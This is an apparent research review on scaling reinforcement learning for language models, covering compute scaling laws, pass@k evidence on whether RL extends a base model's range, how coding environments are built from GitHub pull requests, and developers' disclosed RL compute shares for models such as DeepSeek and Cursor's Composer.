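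Model size changed the performance ceiling more than any other choice in the table. The 17Bx16 model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has 16 experts. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with about one-sixth of the RL compute. This comparison excludes pretraining, where the larger model needs more compute per token, so the saving in total compute could be much smaller or even negative. The two models also differ in ways other than size.

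Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made a cleaner comparison by using seven models from one family, Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained both base and instruction-tuned versions with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 more from the same source. The failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, followed a power law in compute:

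log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

E(N) is a constant for each model size N. The exponent k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns. It rises with size but can't exceed K_max, and it reaches half of that limit at size N₀. For base models, the fit to all seven sizes gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what those values imply and the models' measured pass rates.

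| Base model | k(N) from the fit | Cut in failure rate from 10 times the RL compute | Pass rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 6% |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 29% |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 51% |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 56% |

A tenfold increase in RL compute barely reduces the smallest model's failure rate but cuts the largest model's by nearly a quarter. Even at 72 billion parameters, halving the failure rate would take about 430 times as much RL compute.

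Tan and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains from size begin to shrink beyond 32 billion parameters. In the fitted formula, each doubling of size between 7 and 32 billion adds about 4 percentage points to the third column, and each doubling between 32 and 72 billion adds about 3. The slowdown is mild, and only one model in the series is larger than 32 billion. The formula also has a built-in limit on efficiency, estimated at 0.152 when the researchers left out the 72-billion-parameter model and at about 0.09 for Llama 3 models. Efficiency probably levels off somewhere, but these data don't show where for the much larger models that leading developers train.

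With the same small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could make more updates.

Unlike the ScaleRL curve, the power law has no ceiling, but the two shapes are hard to tell apart before a model nears its plateau. Tan and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve with a minimum failure rate also fitted their data well, so it is safest to treat their power law as a description of the middle stretch of improvement.

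Larger models usually also get more pretraining compute, so neither study separates the effect of size from the effect of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by using chess, where models are small enough to train from scratch many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on puzzles. A model got a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

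The researchers used four model sizes and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL to fit a joint law:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L_pt is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term is the pass rate at C_ref, which was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at small amounts of RL compute and 0.99 at large ones. The second term gives the extra pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew with the amount of pretraining data. Model size affected this slope less than data did.

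Chess models with better pretraining started RL ahead and improved faster. The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and started RL from checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. These results directly support the theoretical argument that a better base model reduces the RL compute needed.

The best division of compute shifted toward RL as budgets grew. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the RL share of the best-performing runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting RL early saved pretraining compute but didn't make up for the weaker starting model. Under the fitted law, the best RL share is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These percentages come from tiny chess models and shouldn't be applied to language models, but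 the direction of the shift is some reason to expect RL's share to grow.

### How far a fitted curve can be extrapolated

Few researchers can afford runs long enough to reach a plateau, so Shen and colleagues and several others use a simpler, log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref).

Under the log-linear law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, and C_ref is now the compute at which the fitted line equals the starting pass rate. A sigmoid is almost straight near its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so the log-linear law approximates it well there. In the earlier example with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the tangent at the midpoint gives 0.469 at twice the midpoint compute, against 0.467 for the sigmoid. At ten times the midpoint compute, the tangent gives 0.63 and the sigmoid 0.56. At a hundred times, the tangent reaches 0.86, far above the sigmoid's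 ceiling of 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from their work on reasoning strategies. They trained one version on mathematics and another on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates almost equally well. After that, the straight line was the closer match for the mathematics-only model, while the sigmoid better matched the other model's average score as it began to flatten.

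The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, both in mathematics and for the average across benchmarks. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where individual scores fluctuated more during training. The test was harder than ScaleRL's in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues forecast scores on outside benchmarks instead of on problems held out from the training set. Even so, a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold increases in RL compute that developers have made between one model and the next.

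Ceilings estimated from short runs are especially unreliable. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model trained on mathematics and code scored 36.7% after 200 updates. Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates, so the same run implied a possible further gain of either 11.8 percentage points or 1.3. For the mathematics-only model on that benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed.

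In Cheng and colleagues' log-linear fits, lengthening rollouts reduced the slope by less than the half that Ord's argument implied, at least in runs that capped responses at about 16,000 tokens. Across the fits, the slope against the logarithm of GPU-hours was about 70% of the slope against the logarithm of updates, which implies that compute grew roughly as the number of updates to the power 1.4.

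### From mathematics problems to software

Most of the tasks in these studies were mathematics problems that a model could answer in a single response, limited to 4,096 tokens in the Qwen2.5 study and 14,000 to 32,000 in the ScaleRL study. None of the main curves came from a model doing the longer work typical of research engineering, where it edits a repository, runs a program, waits for the result and tries again. Curves for that work could well have a different midpoint, slope and ceiling.

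Success on test problems that resemble the training problems is also weak evidence of ability on other work. In the Qwen2.5 study, RL on mathematics improved other mathematics scores but barely changed results in code generation and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues more generally against expecting one scaling law to hold for arbitrary RL environments. In RL, each change to the model also changes the data it learns from, whereas pretraining data stay the same as the model improves.

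He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative scaling study that includes software tasks, reported in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 billion to 14 billion parameters in several domains, including agentic coding. They separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of rollouts for each task in each environment.

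To compare environments, tasks and rollouts, they used the negative logarithm of the success rate as a loss and measured how fast its reducible part fell as each increased. For the 8-billion-parameter model on software, the exponents were 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments cuts the reducible loss by about 24%, compared with 15% for tasks and 7% for rollouts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain they tried.

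An "environment" in this count can be a new repository or just a different set of tools or test format around the same one. To separate the two, the researchers kept the number of environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants of each of 8 repositories. At the same compute, success on repositories absent from training rose by almost half, from 18.0% to 26.1%. This is consistent with the theoretical prediction that variety matters at fixed compute.

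Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. A 7-billion-parameter model could be trained on the same mathematics problems 25 times with no clear loss of performance, and it overfit only at 100 repetitions. However, their test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the model had little need for variety. The study by He and colleagues tested software skills on unfamiliar repositories, which is closer to what a research engineer faces when joining a new project. For research engineering, a curve that rises with repeated practice on a fixed set of tasks could overstate the return on RL compute, and developers who add new repositories could do better than that curve suggests.

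New repositories require money as well as compute. He and colleagues estimate that acquiring one gives the best return per dollar until its full cost exceeds roughly $40, which they think is plausible for a repository with a working test system. In that case, writing more tasks for existing repositories may give a better return. Running more rollouts on existing tasks still ranked last of the three options.

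The researchers also used their results to write a recipe for dividing a budget, and tested it on a larger model and budget than those used to fit it. The recipe predicted a 51.7% success rate, and the model reached 51.3%. Using nearly the whole budget for rollouts gave 42.9%. The test covered only mathematics and simple code execution, so it doesn't show that the recipe works for software repositories.

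The experiments also used very little compute. The largest used about 8e19 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the first RL phase of DeepSeek's R1 used nearly 8,000 times as much. The ScaleRL study came closer to industrial scale, but its longest run would take only ten hours on a cluster of 10,000 chips. No public experiment has measured how performance on software tasks grows with RL compute at close to the scale of a leading developer's training run.

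*daVinci-Env* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gains for larger models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Scores for models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters rose approximately with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Adding the project's own environments to an existing collection raised scores by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the software connecting it to the repository. Because the curves plot scores against training steps, they don't show how scores grow with RL compute.

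*SWE-Master* (2026) measures the effect of RL on a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked examples. RL raised the model's score from 57.8% to 61.4% when it made one attempt at each issue. When it made eight attempts and a simulated verifier picked one, it scored 70.2% without RL and 70.8% with it. The gain from RL shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 0.6, which suggests that, in this case, RL mostly made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt at issues it could already fix.

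## Experiments on whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can reach

RL may only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or it may also teach the model to solve problems that were beyond it. The SWE-Master experiment suggested the former, because RL added little once the model had eight attempts at each issue. If RL adds only reliability, it can't replace a larger pretraining run, and a developer who wants a model to solve harder problems has to start from a better base model.

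### Measuring range with pass@k

Researchers usually measure the range of problems a model can solve with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and pass@k is the average of this over the whole test. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, a model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, it solves six of them every time and the other four never.

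| Attempts (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

RL has made this model twelve times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but has also left it unable to solve four problems it could solve before.

### The case that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found curves that cross like this in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning by comparing open models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The mathematics comparisons started from Qwen2.5 base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B. The coding comparisons started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

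The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one run that Yue and colleagues tracked during training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so more RL was narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

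A model can get a mathematics answer right by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school-level problems they checked. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

They then tried to show that the base model would have written the RL model's solutions anyway. They collected 16 answers from each model on two competition problems and calculated the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The RL model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which means the base model could predict them easily.

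The perplexity evidence is the weakest part of the case, partly because it rests on two problems and partly because perplexity is an average over tokens. A long, predictable answer can have low perplexity even if the few tokens that solved the problem were very unlikely. Suppose a 2,000-token answer depends on a five-token idea, and the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1%. At that point in the answer, the base model would produce the idea about once in ten billion attempts. If the other tokens have a perplexity of 1.20, the whole answer still has a perplexity of only 1.21. An RL model that repeats parts of the question would lower the average further without making its key step any more likely under the base model.

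The crossing curves are stronger evidence, but they come from particular RL runs. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment might give a different result. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, so a network of that size could learn to solve problems beyond the base model's range.

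### Longer training, and the value of rare successes

ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu at Nvidia, tested longer and more varied RL. It took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on R1's reasoning and trained it for thousands of updates on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. RL recipes often penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy, and ProRL periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. Its team reported that the training extended the range of problems the model could solve, particularly on puzzles where the starting model did badly.

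*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, tested this with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. Out of about 3,400 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve, so longer training removed more questions from the model's range than it added. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried.

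Some of the limit came from the training recipe. ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 updates with 16 rollouts per problem. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem, and mathematics scores began to rise again. RL can only reinforce approaches that appear in the rollouts. An approach that the model uses once in 200 attempts has an 8% chance of appearing in 16 rollouts and a 92% chance of appearing in 512.

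A single success in thousands of attempts may also be weak evidence that a model can solve a problem. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point to a mathematics test with only 30 different answers, on which the starting model reached 100% given 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those 30 answers would have a 99% chance of solving a given problem within 128 attempts. They prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths. After GRPO, the figures were 23% and 12%.

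An engineer would care much more about that last figure than about pass@1,000. If a model finds the cause of a diverging training run once in 500 attempts, someone has to recognise the right explanation among 499 wrong ones. Good tests can identify the right one for some bugs, but research code often lacks them, and each attempt may need an expensive experiment.

Making a model more reliable on small tasks can also let it complete larger ones that it almost never completed before. Suppose a job has ten parts and a model gets each part right 30% of the time, so it completes the whole job about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate for each part to 90%, the model completes the job 35% of the time. At large k, pass@k on the separate parts would barely change, while pass@1,000 on the whole job would rise from under 1% to nearly 100%. Real work allows checking and retrying, so these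 numbers are only illustrative, but the same training may be described as "sharpening" when measured on short tasks and as "new ability" when measured on long ones.

### Controlling what the model learns in each stage

It is hard to know whether an ability is new in an ordinary model, because few people outside the developers know what was in the pretraining text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and the tests went up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every intermediate step was correct, which removed lucky guesses.

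On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, whichever problems it trained on, which matches what Yue and colleagues saw. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when RL trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. The benefit disappeared when the RL problems were already familiar or far too hard. The two sides of the dispute may therefore have been testing different kinds of problem, since mathematics and coding benchmarks, unlike invented puzzles, resemble a lot of pretraining text.

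A second experiment varied how often the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. All the pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations. When these examples made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the setting. At 1%, RL succeeded, and the model solved problems there with up to 20 operations. The base model therefore needed enough examples from the setting, but they did not have to include longer problems. The threshold is hard to apply to real training, where 1% of 15 trillion tokens would be 150 billion.

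Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report the clearest case of RL taking a model beyond its starting point. They invented a small programming language for a factory puzzle, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800, so its average success rate was below roughly one in 4,000. RL with a pass-or-fail score did not help, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and later switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 updates the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

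Training with partial credit had made the model good enough at the puzzles for ordinary RL to work. Partial credit suits software because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. But the model could already program, and in the group's other experiments, on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution from those in training.

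In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL and pretraining affected different measures. RL steadily raised pass@1, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise it further. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already rated likely. On hard puzzles, it brought some correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. That mixture helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose even though RL promoted correct moves that the model had almost never made.

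### How mid-training changes the comparison

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between RL and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of the budget for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that difficulty, while using 80% was better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these harder problems, combining mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Next-token prediction can apparently replace some RL if the training text is close to the RL tasks, though neither method did best alone.

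Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, mixed the training stages together instead of running them separately. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, adding mid-training text to the last part of pretraining and to all of RL. For the same total compute, mixing gave higher accuracy than separate stages at larger budgets but lower accuracy at intermediate ones. The model trained in separate stages was ahead on the basic puzzles before RL, but the best mixed models had overtaken it after RL, so a developer who chose a base model by its score before RL would have picked the wrong one.

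### Tasks with many steps

The early studies mostly tested single answers. An agent can also use what it learns from one action to choose the next, which no number of separate one-step attempts can reproduce. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. They conclude that RL expands what an agent can solve specifically when one search depends on another. But the result was also five gained and one lost on questions with two independent searches, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five.

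*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports broader evidence from four interactive benchmarks, including multi-turn coding. RL models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, yet their individual actions were no better on average. Given the same situation in the coding task, the RL model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time and solved 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the starting model. Its advantage shrank or vanished when few turns were left to recover.

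This is probably the most relevant result here for research engineering, because recovering from mistakes is a large part of debugging. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also reports better error recovery and self-checking after RL. However, error recovery was still the weakest of the agent's measured skills, and the researchers suspect that it needs dedicated training data.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, on command-line tasks, the starting model gave the RL model's individual actions probabilities close to those the RL model gave them. Over a complete successful attempt, the small differences added up to a log probability about 228 higher under the RL model. This is relevant to the perplexity test, but it doesn't prove that the starting model had no other way to succeed. Any particular long attempt is improbable, and the total includes differences in wording as well as in plan.

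### Transfer and coverage across domains

Cheng and colleagues found no general rule for whether RL widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve. After RL on mathematics, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1,024 usually fell, especially on mathematics itself. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training mix reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on a set of programming-contest problems.

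Transfer to other subjects was just as uneven. When Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, one family often improved on tasks outside mathematics where the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one base model will hold for another.

The new approaches that Cheng and colleagues observed after RL may not have been new to the model. For one coding question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used binary search. Binary search is a textbook method, and the base model used it on a different question. RL changed when the model used it, which can make its programs much faster without the model learning a new method.

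### How far one stage can replace the other

Pretraining and RL are partial substitutes on problems the base model already solves some of the time. Either can raise the single-attempt success rate, so a developer can choose the cheaper one. The evidence for substitution is much weaker on problems that need elements missing from pretraining. In the controlled experiments, RL combined and extended skills the model already had, but failed when those skills were absent or too rare.

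Over a wider range of difficulty, pretraining and RL are mainly complements, because RL builds on the occasional successes that pretraining makes possible. RL could continue for several rounds on the same base model if developers kept moving to harder tasks, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The number of rounds a given base model would support is unknown, and it strongly affects how much pretraining an automated research engineer needs.

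None of these studies used tasks that last hours, and their models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading developers. The results on error recovery give some reason to expect RL to help more on long tasks. In the chess study, however, RL made models consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Direct tests would take a lot of agent time. Measuring pass@1,000 on 100 three-hour engineering tasks would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years if the attempts ran one after another, and researchers would have to do it both before and after RL.

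## Training reports on reinforcement learning in coding environments

Developers' training reports describe RL on a scale that no public experiment has reached, with models of up to a trillion parameters working in real code repositories. They are weak as experiments because developers trying to release a better model usually change several things at once. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Using 20 times as much RL on the same base model raised its scores on software benchmarks by 6 to 9 percentage points.

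### How a past bug fix becomes a training task

Most coding environments start from a change that programmers have already made. On GitHub, the largest public code-sharing site, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, often linked to an issue that describes a bug. The issue can serve as the task, and the tests that came with the change can grade new solutions. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automated the conversion of pull requests into environments.

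1. A language model splits each pull request into a fix patch, which repairs the code, and a test patch, which adds or changes tests. The team drops pull requests that have no tests or that overlap with known benchmarks.
2. A building agent opens the unrepaired repository in a container (an isolated, disposable workspace), applies the test patch, installs the software the project needs and writes a grading script. The script runs either the project's own tests or new ones that the agent has written.
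3. The agent checks the script by switching the fix patch on and off. The script has to fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code, and the agent rewrites it until it does or until it runs out of turns. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set.
4. Another model reads the script and rejects it if it only searches the source files for expected text instead of running the code.

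One example is a bug in glyphsLib, a Python library for font design files. The building agent wrote a test that passes mock objects through the faulty code and checks that no exception occurs. During RL, a model would receive the issue and the buggy repository but not the fix or the grading script. It might search for the faulty function, reproduce the error, edit the file, run its own tests and edit again. When it stops, the grading script runs on the model's final code, and the result becomes the attempt's score in the next RL update.

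A patch that hides the exception and returns the wrong result might also pass a test like this. Running the rest of the project's tests makes that less likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) requires that the known fix make at least one failing test pass without breaking any test that passed before.

Developers also create bug-fixing and feature-building tasks that no programmer ever worked on. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes simple ways to create bugs, such as swapping the two halves of an if/else statement and keeping the result if it breaks a test. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feature deletion, in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model in training has to rebuild it. The original tests serve as the grader.

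### Compute disclosed since 2024

At the end of 2024, post-training used very little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU-hours. In post-training, the model also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 series, but the total doesn't include the RL used to train the R1 models.

Two open reasoning models from the first half of 2025 used more RL compute. R1's first RL phase took 100,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the model's total. Epoch AI puts RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at about 1e23 FLOP, less than 1% of what Meta had used to pretrain the original Llama model. In July 2025 xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for an earlier model, a statistic that stood out to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That multiple shows a rapid increase but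 not RL's share of the total.

By December 2025, DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 had passed 10% of its pretraining cost, and the company reported that performance kept improving as it extended RL. Ten percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be about 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times V3's post-training budget a year earlier. Only part of the V3.2 budget went to software, since 24,667 of about 85,000 agent tasks used real code repositories and more than half involved searching for information.

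Other developers seem to have scaled up post-training more slowly. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Qwen was spending about 5% of its pretraining compute on post-training, and that Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Both figures come from outside analysts, so they deserve less weight than a developer's own.

Cursor used a much larger share of compute for training on top of the base model in its Composer models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, according to The Decoder, Cursor put 85% of the compute budget into RL and additional training. The table shows the disclosures as shares of total training compute. Its last column covers only the two Cursor models, which can be compared with a predecessor built from the same starting model.

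| Model | Disclosed amount | Share of total training compute | Gain on software benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training | 0.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 100,000 GPU-hours in the first RL phase | about 4% | – |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | about 1e23 FLOP of RL | under 1% | – |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10 times the RL of an earlier model | – | – |
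| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | post-training over 10% of pretraining | over 9% | – |
| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | 20 times the RL of Composer 1 | over 50%, all post-training | 9.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 7.9 on Terminal-Bench |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | 25 times the synthetic tasks of Composer 2 | 85%, including additional pretraining | 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual |

Some of the shares are measured in GPU-hours, others in FLOP or cost, and some include supervised fine-tuning. These differences are far too small to explain a rise from 0.2% to more than half.

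### More RL on the same base model

Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models, for Composer 2, and for Kimi K2.5, the model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that Cursor used to build Composer 2. The benchmarks are SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains GitHub issues in several programming languages; Terminal-Bench, which contains command-line tasks; and CursorBench, which contains tasks from Cursor engineers' own working sessions.

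| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, as released | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

From Composer 1 to 1.5, the gains were about 5 to 7 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Two models are too few to show whether the curve was straight or already flattening. Composer 1.5 also writes out its reasoning before acting and summarises its work when it runs out of context, so part of the gain probably comes from more inference compute. RL trained it to do both, but users pay for the extra tokens on every task.

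The gain appears to have required a smaller increase in total compute than in RL compute. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training and only just exceeded pretraining, Composer 1's RL would have used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. The 20-fold increase in RL would then have raised the total from 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining compute, slightly less than doubling it. Another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten, so developers can get a large increase in RL for a modest increase in total compute only once.

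Before Cursor trained it, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched Composer 1.5 on both public benchmarks, although it did worse than Composer 1 on CursorBench. Moonshot had already post-trained Kimi K2.5, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, on the public benchmarks, switching to a newer starting model improved Cursor's scores about as much as using 20 times the RL.

### When the base model changes too

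For Composer 2, Cursor changed the starting model, continued its pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, and then applied RL. Composer 2 beat Composer 1.5 by 8 to 17 percentage points, but the scores don't show how much each change contributed. The comparison with Kimi K2.5 also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 leads by 8.6 points when Cursor tests both models in its own harness, but by only 0.7 points over Moonshot's reported score for Kimi K2.5.

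Cursor tested the effect of pretraining separately in a smaller experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It continued pretraining the model with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL run. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's codebase reached higher rewards. Shen and colleagues found in chess that a better-pretrained model got more from the same RL. Cursor's result extends that finding to coding agents, though it rests on only three checkpoints.

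The Composer 2 run also provides evidence on whether RL widens the range of tasks a model can solve. Both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during training. Cursor concludes that RL added new correct solutions as well as making familiar ones more frequent. This evidence is stronger if the best score came from many attempts, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often overtook their RL versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

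Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2 and scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 73.7% for Composer 2. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, harder problems and a new method of giving feedback, so more RL compute is only one possible explanation for the gain. Cursor's Grok 4.7, a joint project with SpaceXAI, had both a larger base model and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours, so pretraining is again a possible explanation for its performance.

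*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, since DeepSeek left its algorithms unchanged. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of DeepSWE, a software benchmark, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. But V4.1-Flash also has a larger and better base model than V4-Flash, so V4-Pro is a fairer comparison. Before post-training, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash had similar scores on the coding test BigCodeBench, 59.2% and 60.6%. After post-training, V4-Pro solved 62.7% of DeepSWE, 11.5 points less than V4.1-Flash.

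Much of that difference probably arose after pretraining. However, the V4.1-Flash base model had a lower loss than the V4-Pro base model on DeepSeek's private code and research documents, and Cursor's experiment suggests that a lower loss of this kind makes RL more effective. DeepSeek also finished training by having the model learn from more than 40 teacher models. A count of the final model's own rollouts would leave out the RL used to train those teachers.

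Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence against Ord's expectation that RL teaches narrow skills. Xiaomi trained a coding agent in about 120,000 environments and found that its scores also rose in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Public software benchmarks cover only part of a research engineer's job, and often the tidier part. The median solution changes 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, but 181 lines in CursorBench, where the task descriptions are also much shorter. In one CursorBench task, an engineer describes a program that reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The cause is a fault in the build tool, and the logs contain unrelated, misleading warnings. Research code often fails in similar ways, with misleading symptoms that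 appear away from the cause.

Models can also score well on a benchmark because they have already seen the answers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions evidence that leading models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified solutions from memory. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, a private benchmark.

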